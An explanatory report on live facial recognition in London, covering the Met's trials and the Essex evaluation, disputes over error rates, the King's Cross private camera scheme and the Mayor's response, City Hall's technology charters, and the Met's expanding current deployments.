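# Facial recognition in London and the response of the Mayor and City Hall

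## How does live facial recognition work, and what did the Met's first trials show?

Live facial recognition (LFR) uses cameras and software to scan the faces of passers-by in real time and compare them with a watchlist, a set of facial images that the operator has chosen for that deployment. The main user in London is the Metropolitan Police Service (the Met), which polices Greater London except the City of London. The Met first tried LFR at Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016 and held the last of its ten trials in February 2019. A private developer also used LFR for a time at King's Cross. The Met regards LFR as a powerful tool for detecting crime and finding missing people. Opponents, including the campaign group Big Brother Watch, compare it to a checkpoint where everyone must show identity papers.

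The trials had already raised many of the questions Londoners later argued over, including who belongs on a watchlist, how often the software gets it wrong, what happens to someone who would rather not walk past the camera, and whether any law allowed police to use it. The figures from those years don't show how accurate the Met's present system is.

### One scan, step by step

*R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on the Met's current policy, describes how the system works. A camera, usually a movable one, captures the faces of people in a public place. Software converts the features of each face into a set of numbers, called a template, and compares it with the template of every face on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If no score reaches a preset match threshold, the system immediately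 deletes the passer-by's biometric data and blurs the face on the officers' screens. If a score reaches the threshold, the system raises an alert, and officers compare the two pictures and decide what action to take, if any.

A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts (alerts on someone who is not the person on the watchlist) but lets more wanted people walk by. In the trials, the Met used the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.55 on a scale from zero to one, according to Fussey and Murray (2019) in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, the University of Essex study from which most of this history comes. Met documents from the time stated that the system discarded unmatched faces straight after processing and that the Met kept the data from alerts for 30 days.

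Searching stored pictures differs from LFR. The Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023) describes how officers compare an image from CCTV, a crime scene or a doorbell camera with a gallery of custody photographs. The software searches the records for one face as part of an existing investigation, whereas LFR scans everybody who passes, almost none of whom the police are looking for. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page also lists a use in which an officer chooses to photograph a particular person and run a check. Officers could do something similar with handheld devices at the last trials, in Romford.

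### Who decides what in London

Nobody at City Hall can order the Met to deploy or withdraw the cameras. City Hall, or the Greater London Authority, is London's regional government and consists of the Mayor and the London Assembly. Under the principle of operational independence, the police rather than politicians decide how to carry out policing. Ministers applied that principle to facial recognition. Big Brother Watch's *The Lawless Growth of Facial Recognition in UK policing* (2018) quotes the government's view that a decision to deploy it is "an operational one for the police".

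The Mayor has leverage over the Met through the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), which sets the force's priorities and budget and holds it to account. The Assembly's 25 elected members can question the Mayor, make recommendations and pass motions, but they cannot direct the police. The London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body set up by the Mayor, gives advice but cannot enforce it.

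Outside City Hall, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was the UK's data protection regulator at the time. The Met's website listed two other bodies, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Biometrics Commissioner, as monitoring and regulating its use of LFR, but this overstated their roles. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner told Fussey and Murray that he could not impose sanctions under his code of practice, and the Biometrics Commissioner's office told them that LFR was outside its statutory remit.

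The Mayor's leverage is also limited to the police. The Mayor has no direct power over cameras that a private landlord puts on its own estate, and the ICO regulates how the landlord handles the data.

### The ten trials

One of the ten trials took place outside London, at the docks in Hull, where the Met was assisting Humberside Police. Fussey and Murray give the watchlist size and number of alerts for each trial.

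| Deployment | Date | Faces on watchlist | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notting Hill Carnival | 28–29 August 2016 | 266 | 1 |
| Notting Hill Carnival | 27–28 August 2017 | 528 | 96 |
| Remembrance Sunday, Whitehall | 12 November 2017 | 42 | 7 |
| Port of Hull | 13–14 June 2018 | 144 | 0 |
| Stratford (Westfield) | 28 June 2018 | 489 | 5 |
| Stratford (Westfield) | 26 July 2018 | 306 | 1 |
| Soho | 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 |
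| Soho | 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 |
| Romford | 31 January 2019 | 2,401 | 10 |
| Romford | 14 February 2019 | 1,996 | 16 |

The Met's evaluation plan had three technical aims, which were to learn how well LFR would perform in real operations, which factors affected its performance, and what functions the software lacked. Other Met documents added broader aims, such as finding out whether LFR was a viable policing tactic, disrupting crime at the chosen events and reassuring the public. The Met had a method for the technical aims, but Fussey and Murray could find no clear plan for the broader ones. The choice of times and places supports their finding. According to briefings for the Soho trial, serious violence there intensified at weekends between 11pm and 4am, but the cameras ran on a Monday and a Tuesday, from roughly eight to four. The crime figures used to justify the second Stratford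 trial came from streets some way from the shopping centre where the cameras stood.

There were practical reasons for some of this. The evaluators needed to test the cameras in daylight, and night-time teams were stretched before Christmas. Those reasons suit a research project, but the trials were also live police operations that used a list of real suspects and led to arrests. Berlin had tested the technology with volunteers, and London's ethics panel thought the Met could have got its baseline data that way. The Met ran one volunteer-only test, in April 2019, after the ten trials were over. Its evaluators told the Essex researchers that the artificial setting offered only limited lessons for policing.

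Accounts of the watchlists differ too. The Met said, in a statement reprinted in Parikiaki's *London Policing Ethics Panel final report on the Met's trial* (2019), that the lists for the final trials held only people wanted by the Met and the courts for violence-related offences. Fussey and Murray agree that the criteria tightened from Soho onwards, but officers at the last Romford trial told them that some entries came straight from the Met's crime-reporting database, which includes unfiltered statements from victims and witnesses. Others in the Met disputed this, and the study does not resolve the contradiction.

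### What the Essex researchers saw

Pete Fussey, who led the social research, watched the last six trials in full. He sat in the control rooms while officers judged alerts, attended briefings and debriefings, and spoke to the teams on the street. Daragh Murray led the legal analysis, working from the Met's documents and from case law. A research council paid for the study, although news reports described it as a Met commission. The Met gave the pair access to everyone they asked to speak to, saw a draft, and declined its right of reply.

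Across the six trials the system raised 46 alerts. The researchers set aside three that came before the street teams were in place and one repeat alert on the same person, leaving 42. Officers rejected 16 of these as not credible. They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four, mostly in the crowd. They checked the identity of the remaining 22 and found that the system had misidentified 14 and correctly identified eight.

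Eight of 42 alerts, or 19 per cent, were verifiably correct. Davies (2019), in *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*, reported for ABC News that the other 81 per cent of flagged suspects were innocent. That goes further than the evidence, because nobody checked the identity of 20 of the 42. The share of wrong alerts lay between 33 per cent (the 14 proven errors) and 81 per cent. It was probably nearer the top, since some of the matches that officers rejected paired people of different sexes or ethnicities.

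Seven of the eight correct matches ended in arrests, though one of those men turned out to be wanted for a lesser offence than the one that had put him on the watchlist. The eighth match was a 15-year-old boy whose case the courts had already dealt with. The Met assembled its watchlists by hand from several databases, nearly two weeks ahead for Soho, and they were always somewhat out of date.

The study lists the similarity scores for the Soho and Romford alerts. All nine people whom officers wrongly stopped at those trials had scored between 0.55 and 0.60. Six of the eight correct matches scored 0.61 or more, and the other two scored 0.56. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine wrong alerts, but also two correct ones. Seventeen stops are far too few to set a policy on, but this trade-off could have been examined.

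Officers were told in briefings that an alert alone never proved identity, but in two briefings they also heard praise for the technology, which one officer called "100% effective" at spotting people on the list. Officers first rejected a match midway through the third trial that Fussey watched. Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". Control-room staff sometimes radioed a description to the street while still assessing a match, and each time officers attempted a stop. At Romford the street teams had handheld devices that received the alerts directly and also displayed possible matches below the threshold. At the second Romford trial, street teams rather than the control room made the decisive choice to intervene on at least five occasions. Two of the five people were correctly matched. Another was a 14-year-old in school uniform, whom five plainclothes officers surrounded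 and led by the wrists into a side street. The control room later judged that match not credible.

Human judgment, the system's main safeguard, was unreliable in both directions. Officers could not simply have trusted the control room, because one of the two correct street decisions concerned a match that the control room had rejected. In Soho, an officer left the van to stop a man while a colleague was still concluding that he was too different in age to be the suspect. The man was the only verified correct match of the day.

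The Met treated LFR as overt surveillance that rested on public consent, and it put out signs and leaflets. But people who did not want to be scanned had only seconds between reading a sign and reaching the cameras, and on the first morning in Soho the cameras scanned people before they reached the signs. At Stratford, avoiding the cameras meant taking an 18-minute detour or paying to go through the Underground barriers. Officers there were told that turning back was not in itself suspicious, but also that it showed LFR was disrupting crime. By the Romford trial, they were told to use discretion.

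On 31 January 2019 officers in Romford made eight arrests, only two of them after camera alerts. Four others were of people who had seemed to avoid the cameras. A handheld check showed that one was wanted for a serious offence, and the other three were arrested for drugs. Another man who avoided the camera was fined £90 for a public order offence after a confrontation with officers. The trial ended early because so many officers were busy with arrests. Walking away from a research study counts as declining to take part, but avoiding the cameras in this trial could lead to a search, and Fussey and Murray argue that consent means little under those conditions.

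The researchers' most serious finding was that it was "highly possible" a court would hold the trials unlawful. No statute expressly authorised LFR. The Met's legal mandate cited several sources of law, but only the common law and the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 could authorise it even by implication. Human rights law requires any interference with privacy to be "in accordance with the law", on a basis clear enough for people to foresee how the police will act. The researchers thought the Met's basis was probably inadequate. They also thought its case for necessity took too little account of passers-by who were not on a watchlist. The earliest legal mandate they obtained was dated 23 July 2018, after five of the ten trials. Their view was the opinion of two academics, not a court ruling, and they drew no conclusion about police use of LFR in general.

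### Why the error rates were so far apart

The Met rejected the study's tone as "negative and unbalanced". Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported the Met's own error rate for the same six trials as 0.1 per cent. A year earlier, Big Brother Watch had published a figure of 98 per cent for the Met. The rates differed so widely because the Met and its critics used different denominators.

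Big Brother Watch measures false alerts as a share of all alerts. In 2018 it counted 102 false alerts and two correct ones, a rate of 98 per cent. Nearly all of the false alerts came from the 2017 Carnival, where the Met was using an older and apparently weaker algorithm. A later tally (Big Brother Watch, 2023) lists 140 false alerts out of 150 across all ten trials, or 93 per cent. Without the 2017 Carnival, the rate is 83 per cent (45 of 54). In the Essex study, it is 81 per cent (34 of 42) if every unchecked alert is counted as false.

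The Met divides false alerts by all the faces that the cameras scanned. The Essex report gives no count of faces, but the sum also runs backwards. If the Met, too, counted 34 errors, a rate of 0.1 per cent implies something like 34,000 faces. For a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020, just after the trial period, Big Brother Watch gives every number needed. The cameras saw 8,600 faces and raised eight alerts, seven of them false:

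- False alerts over faces scanned: 7 ÷ 8,600 = 0.081 per cent.
- False alerts over all alerts: 7 ÷ 8 = 87.5 per cent.

The first sum gives a passer-by's chance of setting off a false alert, about one in 1,200. The second gives the chance that an alert has picked out the wrong person. The two results differ so much because hardly anyone in a crowd is on the watchlist, so even rare mistakes outnumber the correct matches. Big Brother Watch objects that on the Met's measure a deployment could scan 100,000 people, produce 17 false alerts and no correct ones, and still report an error rate of 0.017 per cent. That is right, and the share of alerts that are wrong is the figure that matters for deciding whether an alert justifies a stop. But that share also depends on how many wanted people walk past, so the same software can look good in one street and bad in the next.

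The evaluation of a similar trial in South Wales counted an alert as false only if officers rejected it. Applied to the Essex figures, that method gives a false alert rate of 16 in 42, or 38 per cent, but the rate falls as officers accept more alerts, whether or not the alerts are correct.

None of these figures counts the wanted people the cameras missed, because nobody knew how many people on the operational watchlist had walked past. To monitor the system's performance, the Met kept a second list, made up of its own officers and staff who had volunteered.

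## What happened at King's Cross, and how did the Mayor respond?

A private landlord ran facial recognition at King's Cross for almost two years, using photographs from the police. The Met put up signs at its own trials, but most Londoners learned of the King's Cross system only after the cameras had been switched off. The estate is a 67-acre district of offices, shops, restaurants and homes beside King's Cross station, and includes Google offices and the art college Central Saint Martins. King's Cross Central Limited Partnership owns the land and the developer Argent manages it, but the public walks through it like any other part of central London.

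### Two cameras on King's Boulevard

The Financial Times first reported in August 2019 that "multiple cameras" were tracking tens of thousands of people, according to The Week's *Why King's Cross facial recognition tech is proving so controversial*. Argent defended the practice in a statement quoted in Dezeen's *London's King's Cross uses facial recognition to track visitors*, comparing its cameras to those in shopping centres, stations and sports clubs. It said the cameras used several detection and tracking methods, "including facial recognition", with "sophisticated systems" to protect privacy, but refused to describe those systems. Canary Wharf Group, which runs another large private estate in London, told Dezeen that it was also considering the technology.

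Argent's statement was in the present tense, but the developer later said that the cameras had been off since March 2018, some seventeen months earlier. For three weeks, the public had argued about a system that was not running. The people who wrote the statement either didn't know the cameras were off or chose not to mention it.

Sadiq Khan, the Mayor, wrote to Robert Evans, the chief executive of the King's Cross development, within days of the report. BBC News' *London mayor quizzes King's Cross developer on facial recognition* reports that Khan told Evans there was "serious and widespread concern" about whether the cameras were legal. Khan had no power over a private landlord's cameras, so he could do little more than ask for more information about how Argent was using them, and for reassurance that the company had been talking to ministers and the ICO to make sure it complied with the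 law. He also called for new laws to clarify how the technology could be used.

Evans replied on 14 August and told the Mayor much more than Argent had told the press. Decision Marketing's *Privacy group urges ICO to spank King's Cross developer* quotes him as saying that the estate had introduced a "limited facial-recognition capability" in 2015, on two cameras along King's Boulevard, and that it had not operated for over 12 months. He added that an independent company had audited Argent for compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The audit is weak reassurance about the old cameras, because the GDPR took effect in May 2018, two months after they were switched off.

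Evans also described an upgraded system to replace the old one. City AM's *King's Cross ditches facial recognition technology after watchdog savaged plans* reported that it would pick out "flagged" individuals, such as missing people and those who had previously committed an offence on the estate. According to a summary of the letter by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, the system would blur and delete footage of everyone else, and the estate would share information only with law enforcement. Evans said that Argent would work with the ICO before switching the system on.

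The ICO announced an investigation the next day. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, called scanning people as they lawfully go about their lives "a potential threat to privacy that should concern us all", according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. Her office demanded information from the organisations involved and inspected the systems on site.

On 2 September the owners issued a public statement, which Research Live's *Facial recognition tech 'not currently used' at King's Cross* summarised. They said that two cameras had used facial recognition between May 2016 and March 2018, when the owners deleted the data. They said they had never used the system for marketing, but that it had helped the Met and the British Transport Police to prevent and detect crime. Work on a new system had stopped, they added, and they had "no plans" to bring back facial recognition in any form.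 They did not explain why Evans had given 2015 as the starting date. Perhaps the estate installed the equipment in 2015 and began using it the following year.

City AM credits the ICO with ending the plan for a new system. The dates fit, since Evans was still describing the plan on 14 August and the owners had dropped it less than three weeks later. But the owners mentioned only a "broad debate" and the prospect of new regulation, and by then they also faced criticism from the Mayor and a good deal of hostile press coverage. Khan's letter made the plan public, but only the regulator had legal power over it.

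### Seven photographs and a wrong answer

In June 2019, The Times reported criticism of Greater Manchester Police over its use of facial data on 18 million shoppers at the Trafford Centre. On 18 July, before the King's Cross story broke, Siân Berry, a Green member of the London Assembly, asked Khan whether the Met had worked with any private organisation "in this way" outside its own trials, according to the Greater London Authority's website. Khan replied in August that the Met "has not worked with any retailers or private sector organisations" that used live facial recognition and had no current plans to, the Enfield Independent reported.

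That was wrong, and Khan corrected it on 4 September. In an update quoted in The Register (2019), he said the Met had "just now" told him that its original information was incorrect and that it had shared images with the owners of King's Cross. The British Transport Police had also denied any part in the scheme earlier that week, but on the Friday it told the BBC that its local teams had shared pictures of "a small number of convicted offenders" between 2016 and 2018 (BBC News, *Met Police gave images for King's Cross facial recognition scans*).

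Khan asked the Met for a full report, and Sophie Linden, the deputy mayor for policing, released it in October. BBC News' *Met police admits it lacks records of King's Cross face matches* sets out the main findings. Police in the borough of Camden made an agreement with the estate and gave it seven images. The agreement ran from May 2016 to March 2018, the same period the cameras were in use. The Met had no record of whether the system matched any of the images or whether officers acted on a match. It blamed databases not designed for this kind of audit and "the limitations of corporate memory".

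The report also disclosed a second agreement, from the start of 2019, under which the Met shared no images. Berry said the Met now claimed it had included facial recognition in this agreement by mistake. If so, somebody in the force signed it without noticing that it covered facial recognition on a private estate, in the same weeks that the Met was finishing its own much-disputed trials. The Met apologised again for misinforming the Mayor and the Assembly, and told its local commanders not to make their own agreements on LFR.

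The Metropolitan Police's *Freedom of Information Request Reference No* (2019), a reply dated 16 December, shows that a chief inspector, a middle-ranking officer, authorised the scheme. The seven pictures came from the Met's database of custody photographs. The Met relied on its common law powers, and under the agreement a named officer would be told of any match. The Met had no documents showing whether it had carried out a privacy assessment or looked at one by the estate. It also disclosed a policy, effective from 5 September 2019, that "at present" ruled out working with any private body on facial recognition systems that the police did not run.

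According to the reply, the sharing took place between October 2016 and April 2017, a much shorter period than the October report gives. Both may be right if the agreement lasted nearly two years and officers sent all seven images in the first half of it, but the Met did not say so. Accounts also differ on who was in the pictures. The BBC quotes the report as describing people who had been arrested and then charged, cautioned or warned. Privacy International's *King's Cross has been watching you* quotes another passage, in which Camden police supplied images of "wanted individuals, known offenders and missing people". The second passage may describe whose images the agreement allowed officers to send, and the first whose images they sent.

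Seven is a very small number compared with the tens of thousands of people who, according to Dezeen, visited the estate each day. Big Brother Watch also obtained details from Argent, which said that at least two security officers, one of them often a police employee, had checked each match, and that it kept data from matches for up to 30 days. A police employee may well have seen matches that the Met had no record of.

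### What the Mayor's office knew

MOPAC, the Mayor's policing office, had passed on what the Met told it. OnLondon's *Can we have trust in the Metropolitan Police* reports that Khan apologised to Berry and then explained the error to the Assembly. The officers responsible for King's Cross had not communicated with whoever at the Met was answering MOPAC. Berry asked whether Khan and MOPAC were being "pro-active enough and curious enough" about human rights problems before the Met stumbled into them. She pointed to the Met's gangs matrix, a database of suspected gang members, where an ICO investigation had also found local inconsistencies in how police shared data. Khan replied that he was aware of the issues and that the Met had conducted its own ten trials properly.

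In fairness to MOPAC, its staff could hardly be expected to know about a borough agreement that the Met's own central imaging team had, by the Met's account, only just discovered.

The dates weaken that defence. OnLondon says the correction came six days after the Mayor's first answer, so the denial dates from about 29 August. By then King's Cross had been in the news for more than two weeks, and the Mayor had a letter from Evans about a planned system that would share information with law enforcement. One call to the police in Camden might have settled the matter. The Met issued its correction only after the owners had publicly named both police forces as beneficiaries of the cameras. Berry's criticism seems right, because MOPAC had a specific question about a known type of arrangement and relied on the Met's word when there was an obvious place to check.

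Police were supposed to tell Tony Porter, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, about formal partnerships of this kind, and he had already blocked the one in Manchester. But he told the BBC that there were no standards for deciding who belonged on a private operator's watchlist or whether its equipment was good enough. Linden promised that the Met would not deploy LFR again until it had dealt with the ethics panel's conditions, but her promise did not cover private cameras.

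### How the ICO's investigation ended

The ICO does not appear to have published a finding on King's Cross. The best evidence that it reached one is an entry in its log of information requests, *IC-389598-Z4N3* (2025), which records a request for a copy of "an outcome letter sent to King's Cross in ...". The ICO released only part of the information in June 2025. If the request describes the letter accurately, the investigation ended within about four months of its announcement.

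The King's Cross case probably ended with advice and no penalty. In the ICO's *The use of live facial recognition technology in public places* (2021), a formal opinion on use outside law enforcement, Denham reported that her office had completed six investigations. All the organisations concerned had stopped using LFR and, where relevant, had assured the ICO that they had deleted the biometric data. The ICO gave them advice and closed the cases without further action. Some of the cases fell under the Data Protection Act 1998, which was in force the whole time the King's Cross cameras were in use. These details fit King's Cross, but the ICO's summary doesn't name the organisations, so the link is an inference.

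Transparency was a central issue in every investigation, and organisations often gave too little thought to whether they needed the technology. Denham concluded that there was "a high bar" for the lawful use of LFR to scan everybody in a public place. She did not see it as her role to endorse or ban particular technologies.

### The Emerging Technology Charter

City Hall's general answer to such cases was a set of voluntary guidelines. On 30 July 2020 Khan announced, in Greater London Authority's *Mayor to help set course for tech innovations in London* (2020), that he had asked his chief digital officer, Theo Blackwell, and an advisory board to draft criteria that new technologies should meet before anyone deployed them in London. A public consultation followed that December, and 836 Londoners responded, according to the consultation page, Greater London Authority's *Charter for Emerging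 Technology* (2020). Khan launched the finished charter at London Tech Week on 22 September 2021, and Greater London Authority's *An Emerging Technology Charter for London* (2021) is dated 23 September.

The Charter has four principles: be open, respect diversity, be trustworthy with people's data, and be sustainable. The most practical measure is City Hall's request that organisations publish their data protection impact assessments on a central register. In these assessments, an organisation identifies privacy risks and works out how to reduce them. The law requires one for any use of data with a high risk to privacy, but organisations don't normally have to publish the assessments. Blackwell explained in the Greater London Authority's *Mayor lays out pathway for ethical use of future technologies* (2021) that Londoners could not easily find out how anyone had managed the privacy risks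 of a new technology.

Another passage covers biometric data. Private bodies that want to use LFR in public spaces must consider bias and people's rights, and must show that no less intrusive measure could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The Greater London Authority says a technology that cannot meet the ICO's tests should not be deployed in London.

Set against King's Cross, the requests look like this:

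| What City Hall asks for | What happened at King's Cross |
|---|---|
| A plain-English account of the technology, its purpose and, where appropriate, its legal basis | Argent confirmed the use of facial recognition after press reports and would not state the legal basis |
| Publication of the impact assessment | The Met could not say whether it had ever seen one |
| Openness about extra functions, even unused ones | Evans described the planned upgrade only in reply to the Mayor |
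| Clarity about how long the operator keeps data | Argent gave the 30-day limit after Big Brother Watch made a formal data request |
| Proof that less intrusive measures would not work | The Met had no record of a single match |

City Hall could not have made Argent follow any of this in 2016, although Berry and the Financial Times would have had little to uncover if it had. The Charter is mainly for public bodies, and private landowners merely "can use" its principles "where relevant". It gives City Hall no right to inspect cameras, demand documents or impose fines. The legal duty to carry out an impact assessment comes from data protection law and did not exist until the GDPR took effect in 2018, so there may have been no assessment to publish for the period when the cameras were running.

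The Charter would have done even less about Camden police. Its biometric test applies to bodies outside law enforcement, so it gives no specific guidance to an officer considering whether to give custody photographs to a landlord. The Met's own ban of September 2019 addresses such sharing more directly, though the Met could lift it.

### A stronger rule for new spaces

The Mayor has firmer powers over land not yet developed. The Greater London Authority's *Public London Charter* (October 2021) is planning guidance for public spaces in new developments. A developer has to produce a management plan that follows its principles and sign a legal agreement tied to the planning permission. The Charter repeats that technologies which fail the ICO's tests should not be used in London's public spaces, and asks landowners to send their impact assessments to City Hall for publication.

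Berry wanted a ban, arguing in her consultation response, *Draft Public London Charter* (2021), that no private operator could have a continuing justification for LFR in a public space. She thought that if an emergency ever justified it, the police should run the search on their own technology under the strictest rules. Khan had answered an earlier question from her by pointing to the special protection the law already gave biometric data. In July 2021 her Green colleague Zack Polanski complained in the London Assembly's *Mayor refuses to warn against private use of facial recognition* (2021) that Khan would not even caution developers against using facial recognition.

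The final guidance falls between the two positions. A draft by the Greater London Authority (2020) had said only that landlords should not use surveillance "solely" to obtain biometric information, and Argent could have met that condition by pointing to crime prevention. The adopted version drops that phrase and relies on the ICO's much more demanding tests. The guidance has some force in a new square, because the local council can enforce the planning agreement. It does not affect spaces that already existed, including the King's Boulevard of 2016, unless the landowner volunteers to follow it.

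### Did King's Cross lead to the Charter?

The documents don't show that King's Cross led directly to the Emerging Technology Charter, although the Charter came from the same Mayor two years after the scandal and deals with secrecy about privacy risks, the main complaint against Argent. The 2020 announcement lists the experience City Hall meant to build on: guidelines for self-driving vehicle trials, the collection of anonymised wifi data on the Underground, work with Londoners on sharing health data, and the ethics panel's work on the Met's use of LFR. Neither that list nor the Charter mentions King's Cross, and Blackwell did not mention it in his remarks at the launch.

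Facial recognition did help to shape the Public London Charter, but the documented influence came from the police trials. King's Cross may have contributed indirectly. The Charter's biometric passage is based on the ICO's high standard for private operators, which Denham set out in her 2021 opinion after investigating cases of this kind. If King's Cross was one of her six closed cases, it had some influence on the standard that City Hall adopted. The Charter also has earlier origins in a campaign over privately owned public space, which the Assembly backed in 2017.

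The clearest use of the Emerging Technology Charter since its launch is in that planning guidance, which tells landowners to take the Charter's principles into account before they install new technology. City Hall lists the Charter as "Adopted" and still describes it as voluntary. Its web page gives no figures for how many private landowners have followed the principles or submitted an assessment, so it is hard to say whether the Charter had changed how any of them use their cameras by 2026.

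## How do the police use it now, and what do critics and the courts say?

The Met made its first operational deployment of live facial recognition (LFR) in Stratford, near the Westfield shopping centre, on 11 February 2020. Use grew slowly for three years and then very quickly. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using LFR altogether, counts the deployments in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026).

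| Year | Deployments |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 |
| 2021 | 0 |
| 2022 | 6 |
| 2023 | 23 |
| 2024 | 180 |
| 2025 | 231 |

The pandemic probably explains the gap in 2021. By 2025 the Met was running about two deployments every three days. It has now used LFR in every borough it polices, but very unevenly, with 75 deployments in Westminster, 55 in Croydon, 35 in Newham and one in Barnet. Newham's council passed a motion in January 2023 calling for no LFR in the borough, and the Met has deployed it there 31 times since.

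Watchlists also grew, from about 2,000 faces at the last trials to between roughly 10,000 and 17,000 in 2023 and 2024, according to Holgate and Farbey.

According to Metropolitan Police data, the cameras scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and the deployments led to 1,010 arrests, or about three for every 10,000 faces. Garbett gives a higher total of 1,130 arrests and says officers stopped another 925 people but took no further action.

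### From vans to lampposts and handheld devices

Most deployments use cameras on a police van. In October 2025 the Met began a pilot in Croydon with cameras fixed to street furniture such as lampposts. Staff monitor the cameras remotely while officers wait nearby. Over six months, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In June 2026 the Met announced that it would put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

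Croydon's results may not hold elsewhere. The pilot produced about one arrest for every 2,700 people. In Westminster, which includes the West End, van deployments in 2025 scanned more than a million faces and led to 147 arrests, or at most one for every 6,800 faces, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. A likely reason is that many people in the West End are visitors, who are unlikely to be on a London watchlist. Arrests per officer hour would be a better test of value, but the Met has told Garbett that it does not record the hours or the cost.

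*Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (Crow's Nest, 2026), a daily news digest, collects press reports that cameras on Oxford Street would start operating in December 2026. It is unclear whether they were running by early December. The reports call these cameras permanent, but the Met has said it switches on the Croydon cameras only during an operation. Garbett objects that passers-by cannot tell when the cameras are on, because there is no longer a large van to alert them. She also reports that Croydon councillors say the Met never held the consultation it had promised them.

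In November 2026 the Met began a trial of its newest use of facial recognition, in which 100 officers can scan the face of a person in front of them with a handheld device (Big Brother Watch, 2026). Big Brother Watch objects that officers do not need the person's consent. The trial lasts six months (Privacy International, 2026). The Met describes it as a test before any decision on wider use, and limits the tool to trained staff in frontline and custody roles. They may use it to identify someone for a law enforcement purpose, or to judge whether a detained person poses a risk to themselves or others.

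The Met's figures do not include other operators' use of live facial recognition. Hammersmith and Fulham council said in September 2025 that it was adding the technology to twenty of its CCTV cameras, and the British Transport Police has been running trials at stations.

### How often is the software wrong?

The main independent test dates from 2023. The Met and South Wales Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, to test how well their software performed in policing conditions and whether its performance differed by race, age or sex. The laboratory ran the software on recorded footage from real deployments. At a match threshold of 0.6, the software wrongly matched about one face in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000 people, and one in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000. The rate rises with the size of the list because the software compares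 each face with more people. The Met's lists now hold 10,000 names or more, so one in 6,000 is the more relevant result.

The system has done better than that on the street. From January to early September 2024 there was one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1 per cent of alerts were false. The Met raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.62 in July 2024 and to 0.64 later that month. None of the 453 alerts between 11 September and the end of the year was false.

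The Met's first annual report on LFR covers the twelve months from that September. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the main results as more than three million faces scanned, ten false alerts and 962 arrests. Big Brother Watch (2025) pointed out that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. If each arrest followed an alert, there must have been at least 1,924 alerts, which is enough to apply both of the error measures that the Met and its critics fought over after the trials:

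- False alerts over faces scanned: 10 ÷ 3,000,000 = 0.0003 per cent, or about one in 300,000.
- False alerts over all alerts: 10 ÷ 1,924 = 0.5 per cent at most.

In the trials that the Essex researchers watched, at least a third of alerts were wrong. The improvement since then is large on either measure, so criticism of the present system that relies on the old rates is out of date. Neither measure includes the additional wanted people the system misses because of its higher threshold.

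Officers stopped 925 people in 2025 without taking action, but the Met reported only 12 false alerts for the year, so the system had correctly recognised nearly all of them. Many people are on the watchlist because they are under a court order, and officers stop them to check that they are obeying it. At Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. In Lewisham that July, officers making the same kind of check found a sex offender using an app that hid his browsing history, which his court order forbade. He went to prison for 20 months. People can reasonably disagree about whether such checks justify scanning everyone else, but that disagreement has little to do with accuracy.

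### Who gets flagged

Eight of the ten people in the false alerts were Black. The Met replied that the imbalance was "based on a very small sample size" and not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

Whether the Met's answer is right depends on who was walking past. If false alerts fell on passers-by at random and half the crowd were Black, eight or more of the ten false alerts would be for Black people about 5 per cent of the time, so chance could just about explain the result. If a fifth of the crowd were Black, it would happen less than once in 10,000 times. The Met's answer is therefore plausible only if the crowds or watchlists had a high proportion of Black people. Watchlists matter because a false alert happens when a passer-by looks like someone on the list. A list with many young Black men will produce more false matches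 among young Black men in the street, even if the software is equally good with every face.

The NPL's results are the best evidence on the software itself. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on LFR, told the High Court that the laboratory had found no statistically significant differences by gender or race in false matches or in how often the software recognised people on the watchlist. Nobody in the case disputed this. The finding is strong evidence, but false matches are so rare that a test would need a very large number of faces to detect a modest difference between groups.

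Garbett counts 263 deployments since 2020 in wards where the White share of the population is below the London average, and 180 in wards where it is above. In 2025 the split was 145 to 86. The Met attributes the imbalance in its alerts to its use of cameras in crime hotspots. That is a reasonable partial answer, and a ward's residents are a poor guide to who walks through its shopping district. But the Met defines a hotspot by comparison with other places in the same command area, so every part of London has some. Crime rankings within each area therefore cannot by themselves explain why Croydon has had 55 deployments and Barnet one. A central group of senior officers decides which bids for the cameras succeed.

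### The campaigners' case and the Met's replies

Big Brother Watch's oldest objection is that LFR checks everybody's identity, when police normally need some reason to check a person's. This objection would hold even if the software never made a mistake. The group calls LFR a mass surveillance tool that could make London feel "like an open prison". The Met replies that it keeps no biometric data on anyone who is not on its watchlist.

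The second complaint is that Parliament has never voted on police use of facial recognition. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) argues that police forces and private companies have adopted an intrusive technology without specific legislation to govern it. The group wants the Met to stop using it until Parliament passes a law. Liberty, a human rights organisation, also wants the rules to extend well beyond street cameras. Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) discusses who should authorise the technology, for which purposes, and whether police should be able to use it to search other public records. The Met accepts that no statute specifically covers LFR. It relies on the common law duty to prevent and detect crime, together with data protection, equality and human rights law and its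 own published policy.

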